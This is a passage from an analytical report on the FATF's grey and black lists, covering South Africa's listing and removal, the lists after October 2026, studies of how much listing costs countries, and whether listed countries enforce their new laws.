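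The confirming visit can itself become an obstacle. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since 2010. By 2014 the FATF had accepted that both had dealt with their original action plans on paper, but it was too dangerous to visit and check. The Democratic Republic of the Congo nearly had a similar problem in 2026, when the FATF warned that a public health emergency might affect the timing of its visit.

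The FATF sets no fixed penalty for missing a deadline. All the deadlines in Cameroon's and Haiti's plans had expired by June 2026, and the FATF responded by encouraging both countries to continue. This is reasonable in Haiti's case, because its government controls so little of the country. But it means that the FATF, like the Security Council, sometimes has no good way to respond to a state that cannot do what it asks.

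### The black list

The black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", has two levels of severity. For Myanmar, the FATF asks governments to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means asking more questions about the customer, the source of the money and the purpose of a payment. For Iran and North Korea, it also asks for countermeasures, which can include banning the country's banks from opening branches or restricting business with the country. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), based on a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reports that the FATF called for four countermeasures against Iran.

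The FATF explicitly does not call for enhanced due diligence on countries on the grey list, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. It only asks governments to take the listing into account when they assess risk. Any financial loss therefore depends on how others react.

Governments respond to the lists differently. British firms once had to apply enhanced checks to customers from countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), the law has automatically required these checks only for countries on the black list. Firms must still apply them wherever they find a high risk of money laundering, so a bank may still check customers from a grey-listed country more closely. But the change weakened one legal consequence of grey-listing in one of the world's largest financial centres.

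### How the lists developed

The FATF's first list, published in June 2000, named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", among them the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines and Russia. The FATF added eight more in 2001. It used a special set of 25 criteria and concentrated on non-members, so the listed countries could fairly complain that the FATF's own members had not been assessed in the same way.

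The FATF added no more countries to the list after 2001, partly because it wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help with evaluations and the IMF disliked the coercive approach. Myanmar was the last country to come off the list, in October 2006. Russia came off in 2002, became an FATF member in 2003 and was suspended in 2023.

The present system grew out of the financial crisis. In 2009, leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked for a public list of high-risk countries, and the FATF issued one in February 2010. The main change was that listing now drew on mutual evaluations, which members also undergo. Türkiye and South Africa, both members, have been on the grey list. Evaluating members too made the system easier to defend, though it does not show that the FATF treats its most powerful members as strictly as the rest.

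### South Africa, 2019 to 2025

South Africa is a useful example because it had capable institutions, belonged to the FATF and went through every stage. A team led by the IMF visited in late 2019, when the country was emerging from what South Africans call state capture, a period of large-scale corruption that had also damaged the police and the prosecution service.

South Africa did poorly in the report, which the plenary adopted in June 2021. It was compliant with three Recommendations, largely compliant with 17, partially compliant with 15 and non-compliant with five. The 20 partially compliant and non-compliant grades were the minimum needed to send it to the review group. Its 11 effectiveness grades were also poor, all either moderate or low.

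South Africa's observation period ran from October 2021 to October 2022. The government did not get its main legislation through in that time, but in December 2022 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed two acts. One amended five statutes, including those on companies, trusts and non-profit organisations, and the other updated the law on terrorism. These acts were not enough to avoid listing, and on 24 February 2023 the FATF put South Africa on the grey list, while acknowledging significant progress.

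The action plan had 22 items in eight areas. South Africa had to:

- ask foreign authorities for help with more investigations;
- supervise non-financial businesses such as estate agents and law firms properly, and punish those that broke the rules;
- make sure officials could find out who really owned a company or trust;
- get the police to use financial intelligence more often;
- investigate and prosecute more cases of complex money laundering and terrorist financing;
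- seize the proceeds of a wider range of crimes;
- update its assessment of terrorist financing and base a national strategy on it;
- apply targeted financial sanctions effectively.

Most of the action plan's items concern what officials do. The legal reforms went much faster, and by late 2023 reviewers had raised enough technical compliance ratings that only five Recommendations were still rated partially compliant or non-compliant. The action plan took almost two years longer to complete.

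| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5 of 22 items complete or largely complete |
| June 2024 | 8 of 22 |
| October 2024 | 16 of 22 |
| February 2025 | 20 of 22 |
| June 2025 | All 22; the FATF approves a visit |
| July 2025 | The team visits South Africa |
| 24 October 2025 | The plenary removes South Africa from the list |

The last two items were on investigating and prosecuting serious money laundering and terrorist financing. This is unsurprising, since a complex prosecution takes years and needs skilled investigators, accountants and prosecutors.

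The order of events partly fits the premise that listing gets countries to change their laws. Ramaphosa signed the two acts before the listing, so the threat of being listed may have prompted much of the change. South Africa also had its own reasons to act, since a judicial inquiry into state capture had finished in 2022 and reformers in the treasury and the central bank already wanted stronger controls. One case cannot show how much each of these mattered. However, the FATF pressed South African officials on 22 specific tasks for more than two and a half years, which the 1540 Committee has no means of doing.

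The FATF (2025) expects South Africa to keep working with it and with the regional body after removal from the grey list, to sustain the improvements. The country's next mutual evaluation is due to finish in 2027.

### The lists after October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no others, leaving 18 countries and territories on it. Côte d'Ivoire had been on the list for two years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four.

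| Joined the grey list | Still on it after 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
| 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| 2024 | Angola, Kenya, Lebanon, Venezuela |
| 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands, Laos, Nepal |
| 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |

The black list stayed the same, with Iran and North Korea under countermeasures and Myanmar under enhanced due diligence.

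Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that the FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), adds that the deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan had passed by May 2025, and that the FATF will consider its next step if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027. Myanmar has the same deadline, after which the FATF may call for countermeasures against it.

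## Whether listing costs a country money

If the theory of market enforcement is right, Vietnam is losing foreign business because it is on the grey list. Economists and political scientists have tested the financial part of the theory several times since 2016, and their findings range from a loss on the scale of a financial crisis to no measurable loss.

### From a list to a new law

The political scientist Julia Morse gave the theory its name. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that a credible public list can move money even if the body that publishes it has no power to punish anyone. The argument has four steps:

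1. The list tells banks which countries have weak controls.
2. Foreign banks check customers from those countries more closely, charge them more or stop serving them.
3. Banks in the listed country lose business and press their government to reform.
4. The government passes the laws it needs to get off the list.

The second step needs explaining, because banks don't usually turn away paying customers. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes the decision as a trade-off. A bank earns something from each customer but risks a fine if the customer turns out to be a criminal. It can reduce that risk by checking the customer more carefully, which costs money. Listing raises the risk, so the bank has to check more, and some customers are no longer worth keeping.

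Enhanced checks can be expensive compared with what an account earns. Banks hold correspondent accounts with one another to make payments across borders. One British bank put the normal cost of maintaining one at no more than £2,400, and enhanced checks added between £7,000 and £20,000. A bank can easily close such an account because of the cost, without believing that anyone at the other end is a money launderer.

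The third step is unusual, since banks seldom ask for more regulation. Morse gives the example of the Philippines, where many families depend on money from relatives abroad. Listing made these transfers more expensive, and the companies that handle them became important advocates of reform.

According to Morse, about 20 countries had a strong law against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had one about six years later. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that an unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of having such a law after 60 months, while almost every listed country had one by then. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. None of them had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than some listed countries.

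This is good evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that it costs countries money. The FATF often lists countries because they lack laws of this kind, and then makes passing them a condition of getting off the list. Germany had no such condition to meet. Listed countries might therefore have passed these laws faster even if no bank had reacted.

Morse's better evidence for the financial explanation is that the countries that complied fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most. That fits governments worrying about their banks, but the pattern would be much the same whether foreign banks had withdrawn or governments only expected them to.

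### Bank lending and payments

To see whether banks withdrew, Morse used quarterly data on cross-border bank lending from 2010 to 2015. The data came from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Listing was associated with a fall in lending of about 15%, after allowing for inflation, economic growth, debt and several other factors. For comparison, the median country's cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 10% between 2007 and 2009, during the worst recession in decades.

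The evidence from individual countries is less clear. Lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list, but it dropped sharply later, when the FATF threatened a more serious listing. Lending to Türkiye also declined, but the FATF was threatening to suspend Türkiye's membership at the time, so the grey list was not the only pressure on the country.

Payments should react faster than loans, because a bank can delay a transfer the day its rules change. Collin and colleagues used monthly counts of payments between customers in different countries from 2004 to mid-2014, obtained from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The number of payments a country received from the rest of the world fell by 7–10% after the FATF listed it, but the number it sent did not change consistently.

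The fall in payments received supports the theory, but the study counted payments without adding up their value, so people may have been sending fewer but larger transfers. The decline was also more likely in payments from countries whose own controls were weak, whereas payments should fall most from countries with strict regulators if banks withdraw because they fear those regulators. There was only limited evidence that trade or other flows fell.

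### What the 7.6% figure measures

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This much-quoted figure does not mean that the economy shrinks by 7.6%.

The figure measures the fall in gross capital inflows, the money that foreigners invest in or lend to a country, as a share of quarterly GDP. It is an average over the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. An economy that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in each of those quarters. When the study estimated each type of inflow separately, direct investment, such as building a factory, fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and bank loans and other flows by 3.6 percent.

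Losing an inflow does a country less harm than losing the same amount of income, because it has to repay loans and share profits with foreign investors. The figure also leaves out outflows. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, these fell by about 3% of GDP at the time of listing, offsetting part of the loss.

Kida and Paetzold studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate is 4.8% with a window of one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2% with four. A wide window includes early and late reactions by investors, but also the effects of elections, bad harvests and anything else that happened in those two years.

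Even so, 7.6% looks too high. Only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. A listing announcement forbids no transactions, so it is hard to believe that it usually does more damage than the crisis did in most of these countries.

### The case that the loss is a myth

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021), the political scientists Case-Ruchala and Nance challenged the idea that listing does any financial harm. They began with Morse's result on bank lending and published a fuller version of their analysis in 2024.

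Case-Ruchala and Nance first reproduced Morse's estimate and then checked which countries it was based on. Many countries lacked figures for debt, interest rates or another control variable, and the statistical software dropped any quarter with a gap. Only ten of the 47 countries the FATF listed in the period were left. The control variables made little difference within this small group, so Case-Ruchala and Nance removed them, which brought the missing countries back and increased the sample from 656 quarterly observations to 2,680. The estimated fall in lending shrank from about 15% to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead kept the controls and filled the gaps with estimated values, lending appeared to rise slightly, but this result was not significant either.

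Case-Ruchala and Nance also used a newer statistical method, which they applied to listings from 2010 to 2020 that they had coded themselves from FATF reports. The method compares each group of newly listed countries only with countries that were never listed, then averages the results. The usual approach compares changes in a newly listed country with changes in all other countries. Because the FATF lists countries at different times, the comparison includes some that were listed earlier and may still be losing business. Those earlier-listed countries are a poor guide to what would have happened without a listing.

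One study found that listing had no significant effect on cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank development aid. An earlier model had suggested that listed countries received less aid, but this result disappeared under the study's new method.

Case-Ruchala and Nance's simple model with all 47 listed countries is precise enough to rule out a 15% fall, but it has the flaw that the newer method was meant to fix. The newer method is sounder but much less precise. Its quarterly estimate for bank lending is a fall of roughly 10%, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which easily includes Morse's figure. So they showed that the evidence for a large loss was fragile, but not that the loss was zero.

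To learn how banks decide whom to serve, they also interviewed a former regulator and law enforcement official who had worked at some of the world's largest banks, along with people at companies that help banks check their customers. From these interviews and earlier research, they concluded that the FATF's lists compete with a great deal of other information.

A bank that can trace a customer's business connections learns little more from the fact that the customer lives in a grey-listed country. Specialist companies sell banks this kind of information about individual customers. One of them demonstrated its software by tracing the business connections between Yahya Jammeh, the former dictator of the Gambia, and a house in Maryland. A bank may also use hundreds of lists, from the UN, the EU, the US Treasury and others, and these often disagree. One compliance officer described 35 pages of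 list titles, with twelve on each page.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for banks that want to open correspondent accounts with one another. Nine of the 107 questions mention the FATF, usually one of its rules, and none mentions its lists. In an experiment, researchers posed as customers and requested financial services that would break FATF rules. Naming the FATF in the request had no significant effect on whether they got the services.

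This account of banks is plausible, but it rests on seven interviews, mostly with people in the United States and other rich countries. Some of the interviewees worked for companies that sell data on individual customers, which gives those companies a commercial reason to think that lists of countries are crude. Banks also cannot always ignore a list they find uninformative. Until June 2026, for instance, British law required them to apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed countries.

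Case-Ruchala and Nance use the idea of a rational myth, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in 1977, to explain why governments would work so hard to avoid listing if it does little financial harm. Organisations often adopt a procedure because it looks rational and professional, and nobody checks closely whether it works. The FATF's procedure has a long methodology, trained assessors and published thresholds, so people reasonably assume that markets react to the result. Governments pass laws to avoid the expected loss, and other governments see this and conclude that the danger must be real.

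OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, is a similar case. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that it has little control over the world oil price. But its members and their customers often behave as if it did, which gives the members diplomatic influence.

### A newer estimate

The most detailed test so far points to a loss much smaller than 7.6%. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, used quarterly data on 86 countries, mostly from 2005 to 2022. The FATF had listed 45 of those countries at some point.

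Lagarda and Verastegui's main difficulty was that banks may react before a listing, because the evaluation report is already public. If banks have already cut back, a comparison of the months just before and after the listing will miss much of the effect. They used two methods that treat these early reactions differently.

The first compares a country's inflows around the time of its listing with the inflows expected for those quarters had it not been listed. The expected figure depends on which other influences the researchers allow for, such as credit ratings and exchange rates, and researchers who choose these by hand may favour the ones that give the result they want. Lagarda and Verastegui used an algorithm that kept the variables that helped to predict either the inflows or the listing. They then repeated the exercise with an algorithm that could detect more complicated relationships.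 The period studied began up to three quarters before the listing, so the estimate includes the effect of banks that left early.

The second method, regression discontinuity in time, tests for a sudden change on the date of publication. It fits one line to a country's inflows in the year before the listing and another to those in the year after, then measures the gap between the two lines on that date. If banks had been leaving gradually for months, the first line would already slope downwards, so the gap would show only the additional effect of publication.

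With the first method, bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. With the second, they fell by 1.2–1.4 percentage points when the FATF published the listing. In an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, the first range equals a loss of $130 million to $260 million per quarter. Moving the second test to the first public announcement gave a slightly larger drop of about 1.6 points, which suggests that some banks act early. Only 40–70% of the lost inflow returned when countries came off the list. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because a correspondent relationship is easier to end than to rebuild.

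Developing countries lost more than rich ones. Under the first method, bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9% in advanced ones. Countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital also lost more, as the theory predicts.

The FATF always publishes in the same three months, so Lagarda and Verastegui tested whether the drop might be due to the time of year. They randomly moved the listings to other FATF publication dates 500 times. The drops after these false dates were close to zero, and the drops after the real dates were well outside that range. This makes a coincidence less likely, although the test did not include dates on which the FATF published nothing.

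There are still reasons for caution. With the first method, the loss of bank inflows is statistically significant only when the model includes other variables, particularly US interest rates. This is puzzling because the model already compares countries within the same quarter, when US interest rates are the same for all of them. The data on bank transfers also end in 2017. Money that moved from banks to informal dealers or cryptocurrency would appear as a loss, so the true loss could be smaller.

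### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly number of payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer received, no consistent change in those sent |
| Morse | Quarterly bank lending, 2010–2015 | About 15% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital inflows, 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment and aid, listings from 2010 to 2020 | No significant effect |
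| Lagarda and Verastegui | Quarterly bank and capital inflows, mostly 2005–2022 | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement comes from how often the researchers measured. If inflows fall for two quarters and then recover, annual figures may barely show the fall. Several older studies that found no effect, including one covering 126 countries, used annual data. But frequency cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Case-Ruchala and Nance also used quarterly data on bank lending and still found no significant fall.

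The studies also differ in which countries they count as listed. Lagarda and Verastegui go back to June 2000 and include the FATF's original list of "non-cooperative" countries. In their main tests, Case-Ruchala and Nance start with the 2010 system and leave out countries listed before then. Their newer method also has to treat a country as listed even after its removal, so a later recovery would make the average loss look smaller. They tried to limit this problem by interpreting only the first four years.

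Another difference is that Case-Ruchala and Nance measure total outstanding bank lending, which includes loans made years ago, while Lagarda and Verastegui measure the new money that arrives each quarter. If a bank stops making new loans but waits for the old ones to mature, the change will show up quickly in the second measure and slowly in the first.

Banks that react before a listing can bias the estimates in either direction. A study that treats the months before listing as normal will understate the loss if banks have already left. A study with a wider window will count those early departures, but it may also count losses from an economic problem that had already begun. This may partly explain why Kida and Paetzold's estimate is so high. Lagarda and Verastegui used IMF data and a similar algorithm, and their estimate for total capital inflows is about a third as large.

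Listing probably causes a modest fall in the money coming into a country, with a larger fall in developing countries and part of it lasting after removal from the list. The SWIFT data and the newest study both show a fall in inflows and a weaker or less consistent change in outflows. The size of the loss is uncertain, and it could be close to zero for many countries. The 7.6% figure should not be used as a typical cost.

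Reform may also bring some money back. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, studied FATF evaluations whether or not they led to a listing. It found that stronger controls reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4%, mainly in goods that criminals often use to disguise payments, but foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

### Why a small loss can still move a government

A government deciding whether to reform does not know what listing will cost it, and it may worry more about the worst case than the average. Morse notes that foreign banks cut off Nauru completely and Vanuatu for a while. Such cases are very rare, but a small country that imports its food and fuel has good reason to fear the same. Case-Ruchala and Nance quote an official who compared the prospect of listing to "a gun to the head".

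Listing may also hurt the people who lobby the government more than it hurts the country as a whole. A local bank that must answer long questionnaires from its foreign partners and wait days for payments that used to take hours will complain to the central bank. These problems need not show up in national investment figures, so market enforcement could work roughly as Morse describes even if the total loss were too small for economists to detect.

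There is therefore better evidence that listing works because governments fear it will be costly than that it works because it is costly. Fear explains why governments may act before they lose anything, as South Africa did when it passed two laws shortly before its listing. It also costs everyone less than actual punishment.

But the fear of being listed depends on the FATF's reputation, which took decades to build, and a new body for AI would start without one. That fear could also fade. If several large countries spent years on the grey list without obvious harm, banks would find it harder to persuade finance ministers elsewhere that the next listing was an emergency.

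## Whether listed countries change practice or only pass laws

A government that fears the grey list can pass laws without enforcing them, and even laws that are enforced may not reduce crime. For example, criminals can use anonymous companies to hold money without using their own names. A parliament can require the firms that set up these companies to identify the real owners, but the firms may keep selling to customers without checking who they are. Even if the firms start asking for passports, criminals can switch to cash, gold or a relative's name.

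### Laws passed

By the end of 2021 the FATF and its regional bodies had published fourth-round evaluations of 120 of the 205 jurisdictions in their network. The FATF (2022) reported that technical compliance had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. It described these figures as shares of countries, but its chart of the totals appears to average grades, so 76% is probably the share of grades that were compliant or largely compliant.

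Many of these countries had never been listed, so the total reflects the whole system of reviews. The best evidence on listing itself is still Morse's finding that listed countries were far more likely to adopt a strong law against terrorist financing.

The timing of the improvements suggests that reviews cause many of them. Lee and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 4 and followed them across two rounds. Scores rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years between a country's evaluation and its follow-up report, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. The order of reviews mostly repeats that of the previous round, so the reforms are unlikely to have coincided with the reviews by chance. However, the 0.07 may understate progress between reviews, because the FATF rewrote its standards between the two rounds.

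Governments also hurry to prepare before the assessors arrive. In a sample of 59 evaluations, the FATF found that nearly two-thirds of countries had completed an assessment of their money-laundering risks within the year before the visit. For more than half of the countries, it was their first.

Over a longer period, the law has changed greatly. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of rules on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst jurisdictions scored better than most of the best had in 1990. Offshore centres started late, but their written rules became stronger than those of most of the large economies that had been pressing them to reform.

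### Laws applied

Effectiveness is much lower. In the FATF's 2022 totals, only 21% of effectiveness grades were substantial or high. The figure was 14% among countries outside the FATF's membership, which make up most of those listed.

| Countries | Technical compliance: compliant or largely compliant | Effectiveness: substantial or high |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members, 2022 | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only, 2022 | 73% | 14% |
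| All evaluated countries, 2022 | 76% | 21% |
| First seven countries in the current round, May 2026 | 93% | 56% |

Part of the gap between technical and effectiveness grades in the 2022 figures exists because the FATF updated the technical grades whenever a follow-up report raised them, but left the effectiveness grades as they were at the original evaluation. For the Recommendation on assessing risk, upgrades to the technical grade lifted the share of satisfactory grades from just over 50% to 75%. If a country started prosecuting money launderers two years after its evaluation, the effectiveness totals did not include that improvement.

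In the current round, both sets of grades come from the same evaluation, and the gap between technical compliance and effectiveness is still large. The FATF (2026) lists the grades of Austria, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. Together they were compliant or largely compliant in 261 of 280 technical grades, but substantial or high in only 43 of 77 effectiveness grades. Austria and Latvia each got good grades on 39 of the 40 Recommendations, but Latvia got good grades on ten of the 11 effectiveness outcomes and Austria on three.

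It is too early to say whether effectiveness is improving. The five FATF members among the seven countries earned good effectiveness grades 47% of the time, hardly more than the 43% for members in 2022. Latvia and Serbia account for most of the apparent improvement, and MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, reviewed both. The two countries may have better systems, or MONEYVAL may grade more generously. Comparing rounds is also risky because, as the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* page notes, the new evaluations use updated standards.

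### Why practice trails the law

Belgium has had most of the necessary laws for years, yet nine of its 11 effectiveness grades are moderate. The FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) attributes this mainly to a persistent lack of resources. Authorities chose money-laundering cases partly by how profitable an investigation would be, which favoured cases with easily seized assets over complex ones. Supervisors seldom fined financial firms and hardly ever published their decisions, and no authority supervised crypto companies.

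If Belgium cannot afford enough investigators, many listed countries probably can't either. Lee and colleagues found that countries with twice the income per person scored about 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on the four-point scale. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because a financial intelligence unit costs about as much to set up in a poor country as in a rich one.

Sometimes a government intends only to pass the law. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force* cites a UN report on Africa which found that some countries rushed through legislation under threat of sanctions, then retreated from applying it because they lacked political will, money and technical knowledge. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, call a similar pattern a stigma paradox. Listing is supposed to shame governments into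 reform, but some comply superficially to get off the list. They claim only that this happens "occasionally", and they also argue that the lists are biased against developing countries.

Action plans that require results, like South Africa's, make purely superficial compliance harder. But a government could still bring a burst of prosecutions before the FATF's final visit and lose interest afterwards.

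By June 2025 the FATF had listed 87 countries, some of them more than once, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Bolivia joined the list in 2011 and again in 2025. The second listing could mean that its earlier reforms lapsed, but the FATF had also raised its demands in the meantime by introducing effectiveness grades.

The best evidence that practice changes comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that detection of money laundering and enforcement against it rose by 31% in evaluated countries, compared with countries that were not evaluated. Some of this increase may be better record-keeping, because assessors ask for statistics and governments that want a good grade have a reason to count cases carefully. The study tested evaluations in general, so it does not show how much listing adds to the effect.

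### Posing as customers

Grades depend on what officials tell assessors. In 2010 and 2011 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested practice more directly. Posing as consultants who wanted to buy a company, they emailed firms around the world that set companies up.

The researchers found 3,773 of these firms, mostly through Google. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in offshore centres and 1,039 in developing countries. The researchers sent 7,146 emails under 21 invented names, approaching each firm twice, at least three months apart. Every email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and some of the wording to see whether firms were stricter with riskier customers.

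FATF rules require that investigators can trace a company to its real owner, so the researchers counted a reply as non-compliant if the firm was willing to set up a company without any photo identification. About 60% of the emails got no answer. Of the firms that replied, 22% wanted no identification at all.

A customer would have had to approach, on average, more than 25 firms in offshore centres before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries. Most American firms ignored the experiment's emails, but of the 660 replies from the United States, 274 offered a company without identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later paper from the experiment by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens.

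This result reflects badly on the FATF's founders, but it gives some support to the idea that pressure changes practice. The FATF and the United States had been pressing offshore centres for a decade, starting with the list of 2000, and Findley and colleagues think this pressure probably explains much of the centres' progress. Another reason may be that an offshore centre's government can watch a small, specialised industry more easily than the United States can watch thousands of firms and lawyers.

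The emails also tested whether reminding firms of the rules changed how they responded. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2014) reports that mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, and that offering to pay extra made firms less compliant. Allred and colleagues, however, found that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law, which fits the idea that these firms had come to take the rules seriously.

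Firms complied more in jurisdictions with better laws, but the relationship was weak. Findley and colleagues compared each jurisdiction's legal score for 2010 with the behaviour of its firms and found that differences in the law accounted for about 17% of the differences in compliance. Among the major financial centres, the United States had by far the widest gap between its laws and what its firms did.

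The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new approaches to firms. By then the FATF had revised its standards and many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership, but firms behaved no better. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. A customer needed to try about ten firms worldwide to get an untraceable company, down from 11.

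These differences are small, and the researchers used a new list of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real. They also call the comparison preliminary. Some countries had instead introduced public registers of owners, a change the experiment could not detect. The registers may not have helped much, since their entries were not verified. The British register, for example, listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The FATF's figures are consistent with the experiment. In 2022 it found that 52% of evaluated jurisdictions had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively. It was then tightening its rules again to require every country to have a register of owners or an equivalent system.

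### Crime

Authorities recover very little criminal money. The estimates that Lee and colleagues collected range from 0.1% to 1.1% of illicit funds. The lowest comes from the policy researcher Ronald Pol, and the highest is Europol's figure for Europe, published in 2016. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that anti-money-laundering rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, and cost businesses more than $300 billion. The FATF (2025) said that over 80% of jurisdictions were still at a low or moderate level in recovering assets.

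Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the percentages recovered are rough. They also leave out deterrence, because if the rules lead a corrupt minister to refuse a bribe for lack of a safe place to put it, there is no money to recover. And they cover the whole world at one point in time, so they can't be used to tell whether listed countries are improving.

Lee and colleagues compared crime in countries that had been through an evaluation with crime in those that had not. They found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years. An effect could have gone undetected because crime statistics are poor, and police who get better at finding fraud will record more of it even if there is less. Four years may also be too short, since a new law has to lead to investigations and convictions before criminals have much reason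 to change their plans.

There is one test of how listing relates to terrorism, in doctoral research described by Insight Threat Intelligence. It used the annual number of terrorist attacks, deaths and injuries in each country. The model controlled for earlier attacks, the quality of regulation, the type of government and several other factors, and it measured outcomes three years after listing to give reforms time to take effect. Terrorism was still rising in listed countries, and the result was statistically significant in seven of eight versions of the model.

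The findings do not show that listing causes terrorism, because the FATF is more likely to list countries with weak institutions, where violence may have been going to increase anyway. The control variables can only partly correct for this. The data end in 2018, before most of the current listings, and the author calls the findings preliminary. They do weaken the claim that listing has greatly reduced terrorism, but many attacks cost so little that even excellent financial controls might not prevent them.

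### Banks and charities

Reforms made under pressure can also do harm. A bank that cannot tell which of its customers in a listed country are risky may drop a whole class of them, a practice known as de-risking. Charities are easy to drop because they bring in little revenue and often send money to conflict zones.

Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic* describes a study of eight African countries by the Civic Advisory Hub, a research and advocacy group. Charities in all eight reported frozen accounts, money they could not access or sudden demands for more paperwork. In Cameroon, the World Bank paid out only 8% of the funds for a major programme because of heavier checks, slow transfers and frozen accounts. Governments that eventually assessed the risk, including those of Nigeria and Burkina Faso, found that the great majority of charities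 posed very little.

Some governments went further than the banks and targeted civil society groups. Kenya joined the grey list in February 2010, received a further warning in June 2012 and had a new terrorism law by October. In 2015 its government made unfounded accusations that two well-known human rights groups had links to terrorism, and asked foreign donors to stop funding them. In Tunisia, which the FATF listed in 2017, the financial intelligence unit almost always flags civil society groups as high risk, and intrusive investigations follow. The Civic Advisory Hub found that repression continued in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria after they left the list.

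It is hard to know how much to blame the FATF when governments restrict associations. A government that wants to silence its critics can usually find a reason, and Burkina Faso's 2025 suspension of all associations working without authorisation may have had little to do with financial crime. But the grey list gives such governments a respectable excuse, and foreign donors find it awkward to object to a law that an international body appears to want.

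The FATF acknowledged these unintended consequences in 2021 and has since changed several rules. Under Recommendation 8, countries should now protect only those charities that terrorists might realistically exploit, and avoid unnecessary restrictions on the rest. In early 2025 the FATF strengthened Recommendation 1, on matching controls to risk. The FATF (2025) reports that in June it approved guidance on simpler checks for low-risk customers, which also covers de-risking. It also agreed on a procedure for dealing with misuse of its standards against charities when an evaluation or follow-up reveals it.

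Charities can appeal to these changes, and in Kenya and Uganda they have formed working groups that send evidence to assessors. There is little evidence yet on whether banks and governments behave differently. Belgium, Italy and Serbia were only partially compliant with Recommendation 8 in the new round, but a country can get that grade for doing either too little about charities or too much.

### The same outcomes under the Council's mandate

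| Outcome | FATF reviews and listing | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws passed | Technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022 | Recorded measures rose 7% in the five years to 2016 |
| Laws applied | 21% of effectiveness grades were substantial or high in 2022; detected money laundering rose 31% after evaluations | No comparable data |
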